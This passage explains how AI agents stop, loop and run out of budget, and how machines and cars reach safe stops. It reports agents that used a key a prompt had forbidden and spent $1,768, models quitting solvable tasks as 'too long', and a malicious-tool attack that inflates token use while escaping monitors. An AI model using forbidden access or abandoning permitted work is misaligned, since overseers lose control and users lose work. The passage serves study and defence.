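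According to Liu and colleagues, a third study, *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), adapted tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks became impossible, either because of the instruction or because something in the environment was missing. It measured how quickly agents stopped as well as whether they did. Speed matters because an agent that eventually gives up may already have spent most of its budget. AgentAbstain doesn't measure speed, but it covers more kinds of reasons to stop that arise mid-task, including failed tools and conflicting evidence.

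### Giving up by mistake

An agent can also give up on a task it could have continued. Backlund and Petersson (2025) described a case in *Vending-Bench*, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. The model starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed its orders had arrived before they had. Its attempts to restock the machine failed, and it eventually decided to close the business. The simulation offered no way to do this, so the $2 fee kept coming out of the account every day. The agent believed the business no longer existed, so it took the charges for a crime and tried to report them to the FBI.

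This is one run by a model that is now long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how often agents give up by mistake today, but it illustrates two separate errors. First, the agent dropped its goal because of a false belief and didn't take the goal up again, although *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs* would allow it to. Second, it treated its own announcement as if it had ended the business. Dropping a goal changes only what the agent is trying to do. Fees, subscriptions and scheduled payments continue until someone cancels them, and nobody could do so in this case.

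### Asking, waiting or abandoning

AgentAbstain gives a refusal the same credit as a question, although the difference matters in practice. A model gets full marks for abandoning a task that one question would have let it complete. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026; also summarized by Liu and colleagues) propose a checkpoint that runs before each tool call and blocks it if the agent lacks a clear specification, adequate verification or the authority to act. The agent must then ask for clarification, do a limited amount of further checking or hand the matter to someone else.

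Asking makes sense when a person probably has the missing information. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the finance manager's time, worth $2, and the company could not recover the money if the agent wrongly paid a $1,200 invoice. If the manager's answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile once the agent's chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 600. For a $30 invoice, the threshold is 1 in 15. So the larger the invoice, the more confident the agent should be before it pays without asking. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested did not distinguish between harmless and consequential tasks in this way.

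The agent can continue other work while it waits for the answer, such as paying the other suppliers. It can also collect several questions into one message.

Waiting makes sense when the obstacle is likely to clear on its own before the deadline. If it is Wednesday, the suppliers need their money by Friday, and the bank expects to be back in two hours, the agent loses nothing by trying again later. It should set a time to stop waiting, because an agent that waits indefinitely has abandoned the task without telling anyone. After a long wait, it should check that the payment is still needed. If the bank will be down until Monday, the agent should report this at once, while the manager can still arrange another way to pay or ask the suppliers for more time.

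An agent should abandon a task when the goal is impossible or no longer has a purpose, and the person who set the task can't fix the problem. If a manager has asked it to pay an invoice, for example, the agent must then tell the manager which invoice it has dropped and why, and undo or report anything it has already started, such as a payment scheduled for Thursday night.

All three choices are easier if the agent puts off irreversible steps until it has checked what they depend on. The travel agent should have looked for a window seat on the next departure before it canceled the first flight. If it had found none, it could still have asked the traveler what to do, waited for a seat to become free or given up, without losing the original booking.

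## Why do AI agents get stuck in endless loops, and which limits stop them?

An agent can enter a runaway loop, repeating costly steps, when it neither finishes its task nor gives up and the harness has no effective counter, clock or budget to stop it. Repetition alone isn't a fault, because every agent works in a loop.

### How a loop forms

Many loops begin with a retry. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay Hadley Paper and gets an error from the bank. Retrying makes sense if the bank's system was briefly overloaded, but not if the supplier's account is closed. If half of such errors are permanent, and a temporary one has an even chance of clearing at each retry, then after five failed retries the chance that the error is temporary is about 3%. This assumes the retries are far enough apart to be independent. If the bank is down for two hours, the agent learns little from five attempts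 in one second.

A loop can also form without any error. The basic harness continues for as long as the model requests tools, so the run never ends if the model always requests another look at the accounts. The earlier lookups stay in the context, and if models tend to imitate their own earlier actions, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected, each repetition makes the next one more likely.

The growing record also makes each pass more expensive, because the model rereads all of it. Suppose the context starts at 2,000 tokens, each pass adds 500, and reading a million tokens costs $2. Reading costs $5.35 over the first 100 passes, but 200 passes cost nearly four times as much, $20.70, which is more than the invoice agent's whole budget.

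When several agents share the work, they may pass it around in a circle. The invoice agent asks a checking agent to approve a payment, the checking agent asks a purchasing agent for the order, and the purchasing agent refers the question back to the invoice agent. Each step is sensible, but no agent has the whole circle in its context.

Subtasks that start further subtasks multiply even faster. If every agent starts three helpers and this continues for five levels, one request creates 364 agents. With a cap of 200 steps each, they could take 72,800 steps in total without any agent exceeding its limit.

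### A loop in a published program

Hou and colleagues illustrate the problem with code from Bisheng, an open-source project. The code sends a conversation to a language model from the company Moonshot, and the model can request web searches. In plain words, it does this:

1. It sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads the "finish reason", a label that comes with each reply and gives the reason the model stopped writing.
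3. If the model requested a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the finish reason is "tool_calls", or is missing, the code goes back to step 1. Any other finish reason ends the loop.

The code neither counts the passes nor limits the time. Its "break" command exits only a small inner loop that goes through the tools the model has requested, so it doesn't stop the outer loop. If the model asks for a tool other than web search, the code adds nothing to the conversation and sends the model the same text again, which may well produce the same request.

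Two other programs in the study have similar faults. LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it gets one it can read and accept, with no cap on attempts. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA reacts to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, also without a cap. Both loops would normally end after a pass or two, so ordinary testing could easily miss the faults.

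### A limit has to cover the path that repeats

Popular frameworks, including LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, have step limits. According to Hou and colleagues, developers sometimes leave these out, switch them off, set them to useless values or put them in the wrong place. They therefore test for "bound coverage", meaning whether a limit applies to the whole path that repeats.

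Suppose the invoice agent may take at most 20 steps per attempt, and a separate checker sends it back to try again whenever the bank's list shows no confirmed payment. If Hadley Paper's account is closed, the agent stops after 20 steps, the checker sends it back, and the count starts over. This can repeat forever because nothing limits the number of attempts. The company also needs a limit on this outer cycle, such as three attempts per invoice.

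Even when every loop has a limit, the limits of nested loops multiply. An agent with 200 steps, up to five tries for each model call and up to four rounds of review can make 4,000 calls. A manager who approved "200 steps" might not expect that many. A single budget for the whole task, shared by all retries, reviewers and helpers, avoids this problem.

### How common are unbounded loops?

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such loops in an agent's source code without running it. It traces how one step can lead to another, including through connections that a framework makes implicitly. It then looks for cycles that contain a costly action or a growing record and checks whether a limit covers them.

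They applied it to 6,549 public Python projects. The tracing stage found 340 suspicious loops in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 then discarded most, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. Uncapped retries accounted for 17 of the failures, tool-calling loops for 16 and conversations between agents for 14. The other 21 were mostly workflows that circled back on themselves or messages that re-entered the agent.

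The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the total, but the true failure rate could be higher or lower. Each confirmed failure is a loop that could run without limit, but nobody observed these loops doing so. Some may never do so in practice, and a growing conversation will eventually exceed the model's maximum context, which may end the run with an error.

However, the tool misses some faults. It handles only Python and eight frameworks, and it excludes agents that accomplish nothing in ways the code doesn't reveal. The researchers found seven failures that the tool missed, but they searched only the 264 projects where it had already found something suspicious. The filtering by GPT-5.5 also varied, with two repeat runs keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. The sample contains public projects with at least one star on the code-sharing site GitHub, and these projects may differ from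 companies' private systems.

Asking a language model to find the loops directly worked less well. OpenAI's Codex, using the same GPT-5.5, found 50 of the 68 failures and used over 30 times as many tokens per project. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Codex, because it had only three minutes per project and the 68 failures were ones IAL-Scan had found.

### An accounting agent's $50,000 bill

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business, describes one costly loop. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026) gives the details of the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and credits them to Mandiant.

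A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile irregularities in its ledger. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed on the record. The agent repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. It ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved.

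The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. At those averages, a 200-call cap would have stopped the agent within a minute, after spending about $670, and a $20 cap would have stopped it at about the sixth call. Neither cap would necessarily have protected the transactions, because the agent could write directly to the billing databases and a single bad entry can do damage. Churchill recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, and that a person or a second check apply them.

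The company is unnamed and the public account is short, so it is unclear whether the agent had no limits or had limits that did not cover the loop.

### Alerts, budgets and instructions that don't stop anything

A spending alert would probably have come too late for the accounting agent. An InfoQ article on billing safeguards for agents (2026) distinguishes alerts on actions, such as renting a server, from alerts on spending. Alerts on actions can catch a runaway agent as it acts, while a company that watches spending finds out from the invoice. The article traces one incident to a login that let an agent rent servers without restriction. It recommends logins with limited permissions, so that the cloud provider refuses expensive requests.

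A "budget" setting may also be only an alert. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant whose account ran up the bill overnight. An attacker who had found a forgotten access key caused the charges, not an agent in a loop, but the requests also went past a $1,400 spending cap. A company should therefore test a cap with a small amount of money to see whether calls fail once it is spent.

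Written instructions are even weaker. The software company Improvado told its agents in a prompt not to use a certain access key. When the agents hit an obstacle, they found the key on the machine they were working on and spent $1,768 with it in one night. The harness could have blocked their access to the key or refused the calls.

### What each limit catches

The table compares six limits as they might apply to the invoice agent. A progress test checks whether some measure of the work, such as the number of unpaid invoices, has changed recently. A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service after several failures in a row and allows a trial call after a pause.

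| Limit | What it catches | What it misses | What it may wrongly cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Any loop whose steps it counts | A few very expensive steps; helpers with their own counters | A healthy run with 60 invoices instead of 40 |
| Timeout | A bank connection that never responds; a slow loop | Thousands of calls in a few minutes | A slow payment that was about to succeed |
| Duplicate-call detection | The same failed payment, sent again unchanged | Retries that change a detail each time | Repeated checks on whether a payment has cleared |
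| Progress test | Busy work that pays no invoices | Actions that improve the measure but not the result | An hour of careful reading before the first payment |
| Circuit breaker | Repeated errors from the bank | Pointless calls that succeed | Good payments after a short run of bad luck |
| Spending cap | Any loop that costs money | Cheap calls with costly effects, such as paying twice | An unusually expensive task that is worth finishing |

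Step, time and spending caps work even on loops nobody foresaw, because they don't depend on judging what the agent is doing. But they stop a loop only after it has used up the allowance. If the $20 cap were its only limit, the invoice agent could spend the whole budget on Hadley Paper's closed account and leave the other 39 suppliers unpaid. A detector that stopped work on that invoice after five identical errors would save most of the money for the other invoices.

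Detectors make more mistakes, because useful work often repeats too. A program that reads a long list page by page makes nearly the same call many times, and one waiting for a payment to clear repeats exactly the same call. Hou and colleagues had to filter out harmless loops like these, and without that filter IAL-Scan raised 41 false alarms instead of 6. They examined code rather than live runs, but a duplicate-call detector has the same problem. It could allow more repeats for status checks than for payments, as long as the number is still limited.

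A progress test, like a completion check, should use a measure the agent can't set by itself, such as the bank's count of confirmed payments. The test must also allow time for payments to clear.

The right step cap depends on the harm from cutting off good runs and the expense of letting bad ones continue. If 95% of good runs finish within 150 steps, a cap of 150 cuts off one good run in 20. Raising it to 300 saves most of those runs and adds at most 150 steps to each bad one. That is worthwhile if a step costs a cent, but not if it costs $3.30, as in the accounting case, where the extra steps could add $495 to each bad run.

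A high bill doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. A chief executive named Jenkins told Fortune (2026) that one of his agents had cost $1,000 in one weekend, but an agent can spend that much on useful work. A spending cap can therefore reasonably pause the run until a person decides whether to continue.

### Deliberate cost inflation

Someone may also cause a costly loop on purpose. Hou and colleagues consider attacks in which an ordinary user can't change the agent's code but can send it a document or request that makes some step fail every time. If the retries have no cap, the company pays for all of them.

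*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a subtler attack, in which the attacker controls one of the agent's tools. The tool's messages lead the agent to call it many times and write long requests. Because the tool eventually returns the correct result, the only sign of trouble is the cost.

They tested the attack on six models in a simulated setup, with tasks that normally needed a single tool. Output grew most with Mistral Large, from an average of 87 tokens per query to 57,255, an increase of 658 times. The smallest increase was about 66 times. Llama 3.3 still completed 96.2% of the tasks in one benchmark while its output was inflated, compared with 98.1% normally. The attack also raised energy use by 100 to 560 times for people who run models on their own hardware.

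The ratio of 658 is large partly because the normal queries were short. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, the inflated query costs about 57 cents, which exceeds the 50 cents per invoice in the example. If every invoice needed one such query, the $20 budget would run out after 34 invoices, even before counting the text the model reads.

A cap on the length of each reply did not prevent this, because the attack spreads the text over many replies. The models could write at most 16,384 tokens per reply, so the 81,830 tokens that Llama 3.3 averaged per query required at least five replies. The filters and monitors that Zhou and colleagues tried rarely detected the attack. Some of the limits in the table would probably fail too. A circuit breaker works by counting errors, and a duplicate-call detector can miss calls that change slightly each time. A check on completed work would pass,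 since the answer is correct.

A spending cap for the whole task limits the loss, but the attacker can then use up the money and leave the work undone. The harness can prevent this by also setting a limit for each tool, based on its normal token use. If a lookup usually takes about 90 output tokens, a limit of 2,000 would leave ample room for a difficult case and still stop an inflated lookup at less than 4% of the length such lookups usually reach.

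## How should a system act as its time, money, memory or energy runs out?

A system has to stop its main work before its budget reaches zero, because stopping properly uses some of the budget too. A drone needs energy to fly home and land, and an invoice agent needs money to record its last payment and report what is still unpaid. Unlike the caps that end a runaway loop, this reserve matters even when the work is going well.

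Suppose a delivery drone has a 100 watt-hour (Wh) battery, and its operator wants 20 Wh left when it lands. The drone uses 4 Wh a minute on the way out and 5 Wh a minute on the way back, when it flies into the wind, and both legs take equally long. If it flies out for t minutes, the round trip uses 4t + 5t = 9t Wh. It can use 80 Wh, so t ≈ 8.9 minutes. The drone must then turn back, although its battery is still 64% full. If it waited until the battery fell to 30%, it would have flown out for 17.5 minutes and need 87.5 Wh to get home.

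The invoice agent's reserve also has to grow during the task. In the earlier example, a growing record made 200 passes cost $20.70. If each of the 40 invoices takes five passes, three more calls to tidy up and write a report would cost less than 5 cents after two invoices and nearly 60 cents after 38. An agent that keeps this reserve stops after 38 invoices with about $1.30 left, while an agent without one pays the 39th, then runs out of money partway through the 40th and reports nothing.

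### How drones decide when to turn back

Many drones return or land at fixed battery levels. An operator manual from DroneUp, a delivery company, describes a drone that starts for home at 30% and lands wherever it is at 11%, which leaves enough energy for a controlled landing. The drone in Sentera's *Critical Battery* warns the pilot at 30% and returns at 20%. Fixed levels are simple but safe only within a certain distance of home. If the drone in the example turned back at 30% and kept a 20 Wh reserve, it would have 10 Wh for the trip home, so it could be no more than two minutes away.

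PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, describes fixed battery levels combined with a rule that takes distance into account. The autopilot estimates how long the drone needs to get home, including any climb, the descent and the landing, and adds a safety margin. It turns back when this total equals the flight time left in the battery, a point pilots call "bingo fuel". Once the drone has started for home, a better estimate does not cancel the return, so a change in the wind cannot send it back and forth. The autopilot can also refuse to take off if the battery is too low.

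The distance rule needs an estimate of the remaining flight time. The autopilot may have no estimate if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. The rule then never triggers, and the pilot gets no warning, so only the fixed levels protect the drone. Sentera's autopilot instead assumes a charge of 1% if it loses contact with the battery, and starts the return. This may end a good flight because of a loose connection, but it does not let a drone with an unknown charge keep flying. A harness that can't read how much an agent has spent must also choose between stopping the agent and letting it continue.

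People can also override the reserve. According to Inspired Flight's *Critically Low Battery*, one of its drones returns automatically at 15% battery, but if the pilot switches it out of return mode, the failsafe does not trigger again, so the pilot then has to watch the battery.

### When more computation isn't worth its cost

Some tasks have no turn-back point because a usable result is always available. An anytime algorithm, for example, gives an answer whenever it is stopped, and the answer improves the longer the algorithm runs. A program that plans a delivery route may find a reasonable route in a second and keep shortening it for the next hour. *Locating phase transitions in computationally hard problems* uses the term "contract algorithm" for a procedure that gives an answer only at the end of a fixed time, so stopping it early wastes the work.

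Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, ask when such a procedure should stop if time has a cost. They write U(q, t) for the value of having an answer of quality q at time t. In simple cases this is the worth of the answer minus the cost of the time spent. The rule compares stopping now with running for one more step, Δt:

MEVC = Σⱼ Pr(qⱼ | qᵢ, Δt) · U(qⱼ, t + Δt) − U(qᵢ, t)

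MEVC is the myopic expected value of computation. The sum covers every quality qⱼ the answer might have after one more step, given its current quality qᵢ, and weights the value of each by its probability. The procedure continues as long as the MEVC is positive.

Suppose each minute a van driver waits for a route costs $2. Another minute of computing has a 50% chance of finding a route that saves another $6. The expected gain is $3, so MEVC is $3 − $2 = $1 and the program should continue. If the next minute has only a 30% chance of saving $5, MEVC is $1.50 − $2 = −$0.50, and the van should leave.

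This rule is called myopic because it evaluates only the next step. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that it is optimal if working out MEVC takes negligible time and if, once another step is not worth taking, no later step will be either. The second condition holds when each improvement is worth no more than the last and the cost of time never falls. The rule can stop a program too early when progress comes in jumps. Suppose the program needs one minute to set up a new search and would save $10 in the minute after that. The rule stops the program because the first minute alone would lose $2, although two minutes would bring a net gain of $6.

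Their longer-sighted version works backwards from the last possible moment. For each combination of quality and time it computes

V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · V(q′, t + Δt) }

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of continuing and choosing well afterwards. A computer can compute the table before the task begins, so the running program only has to look up its current state.

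The table depends on statistics about how the procedure usually improves. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018) that collecting these statistics often means solving more than a thousand similar problems first. They instead predicted further improvement by fitting a curve to the current run's progress. On route-planning problems with 50 to 90 stops, their version that looked more than one step ahead lost 1–2% of the best achievable value, compared with 2–4% for the older table method. Rules that looked only one step ahead lost 14–37% with the new predictions and 34–57% with the old ones, so looking further ahead mattered more than the prediction method.

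Agents built on language models don't automatically work like anytime algorithms. A coding agent may write a working program and later break it, as happened in some of the runs that Cim and colleagues studied. A harness can fix this by saving the best version that has passed a check and returning it when time runs out. For agents that quit early in the AutoLab runs, continuing brought another 4.8 points on average, but whether they should have continued depends on what a point was worth and what the extra hours cost.

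### How a money cap can be overspent

A cap can fail when several workers share it. Suppose the company runs ten copies of its invoice agent on one $20 budget. All ten check the total at the same moment and correctly read it as $18. Each then makes a $1 call, which brings the total to $28.

The remedy is to reserve the money before each call. A worker subtracts the most the call could cost from the shared balance, in a single operation that no other worker can interrupt. With $2 left, two workers can each reserve $1, and the harness refuses the other eight. If a call costs only 60 cents, the harness returns the other 40 to the balance.

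Khan (2026) tested this in *Token Budgets* with three helpers that called a Claude model at the same time, running each version 30 times. The table gives costs in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the harness had to reserve 31 because it could not know the exact cost in advance.

| How the helpers shared the budget | Cap | Calls made | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the total, then call | 60 | 3 | 69 |
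| Reserve from the shared balance first | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Give each helper a fixed third | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Give each helper a fixed third | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The helpers exceeded the cap in all 30 runs when they didn't reserve units, and never when they did. The runs were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works rather than how often it happens. The table also shows that reserving blocked calls that would have fitted. The cap of 60 had room for two calls, but the harness allowed only one. When the cap was split into fixed thirds, it allowed none, because each third was 20 units and a helper had to reserve 31.

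Khan's default estimates set aside about four to six times the real cost. Better estimates waste less, but the most accurate method added about one to two seconds to each call. Reservation also works poorly for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own limits on reasoning.

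A single worker can also exceed a cap that counts each call only after it returns. In another of Khan's tests, a budget callback and a proxy server that worked this way both let spending exceed a 2-cent cap in every run, and limits on the number of steps did no better.

Reservations also need a rule for calls with an unknown outcome. If the connection drops after the harness has sent a request, the provider may or may not have charged for it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents, releases the reservation only if it can confirm that the call never started. Otherwise, it charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement. This may stop a task slightly early, but it can't overstate the remaining budget.

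An automatic refill undoes all of this, because the balance never stays at zero. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive who spent $1,000 in a weekend, had set his account to add another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Many of his employees had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he did not. A refill is harmless if something else ends the spending, such as a monthly maximum or a person who has to approve each refill.

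### When the context window fills

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long task eventually produces more than that, and the model's reasoning often gets worse well before the window is full. The harness can respond in three ways:

- **Truncation** drops part of the record, such as the oldest messages or the results of old tool calls.
- **Compaction** replaces the record with a summary, and the same session continues.
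- **A handover** starts a fresh session, which receives a note from the old one.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how popular agents summarize their records as the context window fills. OpenAI's Codex sets a threshold below the size of the window. When the record passes it, the harness sends the entire record to the model and replaces it with the summary the model writes. Codex has to act early because the model must read the whole record to summarize it, so the context needs a reserve, just as the battery does. Claude Code first tries steps that take less computation, such as shrinking large tool results. Each later compaction summarizes the previous summary, and Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

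The harness usually stores the full record, but consulting it for every question would be expensive, so the agent has to decide what to keep in its context before it knows what it will need. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes at least 26 minutes.

In one test, researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would ask whether some item was in the set. Its answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard way of storing a set compactly with occasional errors, did far better in the same space. Prose summaries are poorly suited to long lists of arbitrary items, so the test doesn't show much about how well compaction preserves a plan or a decision. But "Have I already paid invoice 8,112?" is the same kind of question, so an agent with thousands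 of invoices should look up the answer in the accounts, not in its summary.

A handover loses continuity but can save a lot of money. The 40 invoices in the example cost $20.70 in one long session. Four sessions of ten invoices would cost $5.70 plus the cost of the notes, before any discount the provider gives for text it has already processed. The saving is possible because the agent doesn't need to remember earlier invoices to pay later ones.

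Some models can manage their own context, but not reliably. *CTXAgent* (2026) instructed seven models to do this in three work sessions each. The Opus, Sol and Astra models cut their context when it reached around 50,000 to 80,000 tokens, about a third of the size at which Claude Code or Codex would have intervened. Fable made many small cuts. Sonnet 5.5 cut its context in only one session, and Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never did, so a harness still needs its own threshold for cutting context.

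### Do agents know how much they have left?

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can predict how much budget a task will need. They recorded five models solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions by searching, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to every step and asked the same model either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

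All five models were too optimistic. For every model on every kind of task, ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high. On runs that would fail, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most predicted failure only in the last fifth. Performance on a task was a poor predictor of how well a model estimated. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

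Even these late warnings were useful. Ending a run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The real savings would presumably be smaller, because asking the question at each step also uses tokens. After training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether a puzzle was feasible with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Its ranges still missed the true figure more than half the time, and training on one kind of task carried over poorly to another.

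Agents can also be too pessimistic about whether they can finish a task within their limits. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle that takes up to 4,095 moves with 12 disks. All the solutions fitted within the models' limits, but the models sometimes gave up and said the answer would be too long. Giving up in this way accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Developers call this behavior "context anxiety", though the study's findings don't depend on whether models feel anything.

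Models overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24% when they expressed this worry, and underestimated by 19% when they didn't. The underestimates fit the optimism that Lin and colleagues found in agents that kept working. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating leads models to give up, but they asked for the estimates after the models had answered, so giving up may have caused the overestimates instead.

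The problem can be specific to certain models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended its work too soon as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, so the harness had to start fresh sessions. With Claude Opus 4.5 the behavior largely disappeared, and Anthropic removed the fresh sessions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues from this case that developers should keep questioning the assumptions about a model that are built into its harness. All six models in the Hanoi study date from 2025, so its results may not apply to current models either.

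A harness can report to the agent how much of its budget is left. The one in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds the used and remaining budget for each tool to the context at every step. *LOCA-bench* (2026) includes an option to report the remaining context after each tool call. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the agent has to check its budget itself, using one tool for money and another for time, and the harness stops the run when either runs out. This keeps the context shorter, but an agent that doesn't check gets no warning.

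The agent needs to know both its remaining budget and what the rest of the work will cost. The harness can estimate that cost from past spending, and in the warehouse task such estimates were often as good as the agents' own predictions of total cost. But they are accurate only if costs stay level. After ten invoices, the agent in the example has spent $1.43, so the estimate for all 40 is $5.70, but processing them in one long session actually costs $20.70.

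### What a partial result and a handover should contain

A partial result is useful if each piece in it is complete. If money is short, 38 invoices that an agent has checked, paid and recorded are worth more than 40 that it has only opened and compared. An agent that may not finish should also start with the suppliers who charge for late payment. If the result is a written answer, the agent should mark which parts it has checked and which are guesses.

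*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of advice from Anthropic, describes two things that go wrong when an agent leaves no proper record. Agents that attempt too much at once run out of context in the middle and leave code that is broken and undocumented. Later sessions see that a lot of work exists and wrongly declare the project finished. A handover therefore has to describe what is missing as clearly as what is done. For the invoice agent, it should contain:

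1. The manager's instructions in their original words, including the Friday deadline and the spending limit.
2. The 38 invoices it has paid, each with the bank's reference number so that someone else can check it.
3. Anything uncertain, such as a payment that the bank has accepted but not confirmed.
4. The two unpaid invoices, and the reason they are unpaid, which is a lack of money and not a problem with either invoice.
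5. The next step, and how much time and money it needs.

The harness can fill in the second item from the bank's records. The agent should write the rest while it can still afford to. In the example, it stopped with about $1.30 left, enough to cover the 60 cents it costs to tidy up and write the note. A fresh session starting from that short note could then pay the last two invoices for less than 20 cents in running costs, whereas the old session would have needed about $2.

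## How can a system stop without causing harm by stopping?

Stopping can cause harm, like any other action. A delivery drone that cuts its motors in midair falls. If the invoice agent stops between sending a payment and recording it, someone may pay the supplier again. A system therefore has to stop in a safe state, one in which it can remain stopped without causing harm. Which states are safe depends on the surroundings, so engineers of factory machines, cars and spacecraft have developed different rules.

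### Three ways to stop a machine

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, part of a robot arm's manual, describes the three categories of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

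| Category | Right for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
| 0: cut the power | A conveyor belt that has caught someone's sleeve and halts almost at once without power | A heavy saw blade, which spins on for a minute because its motor can no longer brake it |
| 1: brake, then cut the power | The same saw blade, if its motor can brake it in three seconds | A robot arm whose motor controller has failed, because that controller would do the braking |
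| 2: brake, keep the power on | An arm that holds up a heavy part while the operator changes the program | An arm that somebody reaches under to clear a jam, because a false signal could still move it |

A machine can keep moving after its power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users of its equipment to keep everyone out of the area while a machine coasts to a halt. Cutting the power can also drop a load that only power holds up, such as scrap metal hanging from a crane's electromagnet.

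Wenglor, a maker of industrial sensors, writes in *Stop Category* that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutting down when there is danger, but category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. It describes category 1 as a stop in which the power goes off after a delay. A fixed delay is a useful precaution because the machine then loses power even if the braking fails.

### Why a reset must not restart the machine

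ISO 13850 (current edition 2015) covers emergency stops. According to *Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of the standard, the stop must stay in force until someone deliberately resets it by hand, for example by twisting the button out. The reset must not restart the machine, but only allow someone to restart it with a separate start command.

Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop button on a packing machine and reaches in to free a crushed box. A colleague at another panel sees that the line is down and twists the button out. If releasing the button restarted the machine, it would close on the worker's arm. The colleague may not know why somebody pressed the button or whether the danger has passed, and requiring a separate start command gives people a chance to check.

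The same rule would suit the invoice agent. If the finance manager suspends it on Wednesday and lifts the suspension on Thursday, the agent shouldn't immediately send every waiting payment, because the manager may have lifted the suspension only to look at the queue.

An emergency stop isn't always useful. ISO (2015) exempts machines where it would not reduce the risk, along with hand-held ones.

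### What counts as a safe stop for a car?

A factory can keep people away from a stopped machine, but a car that stops on a public road is in other people's way. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, uses "minimal risk condition" to mean a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

The level of automation determines who must bring the car to this condition. At levels 1 and 2, the driver does. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over and decides whether a stop is necessary. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system must be able to reach the condition without help. That can require spare equipment. In one J3016 example, a car loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to stop safely.

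J3016 allows a level 4 car to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its own lane, leaving traffic or returning to a depot. The right choice depends on the vehicle and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, a highway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might halt immediately.

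The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this flexibility makes the definition of level 4 circular (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can manage, any system that can stop the car reaches it, and level 3 is no longer a separate category.

He proposes distinguishing the "attainable" condition, which the car can reach with its driving system as it is, from the "expected" one, which it could reach with a working driving system. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets both standards. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do and still fall short of what people should expect, because the rest of the car could have reached the shoulder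 if the driving system hadn't failed.

Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the car is hard to draw. The brakes, for instance, could belong to either. His version still has a practical advantage, because designing a system badly can't lower the standard it has to meet.

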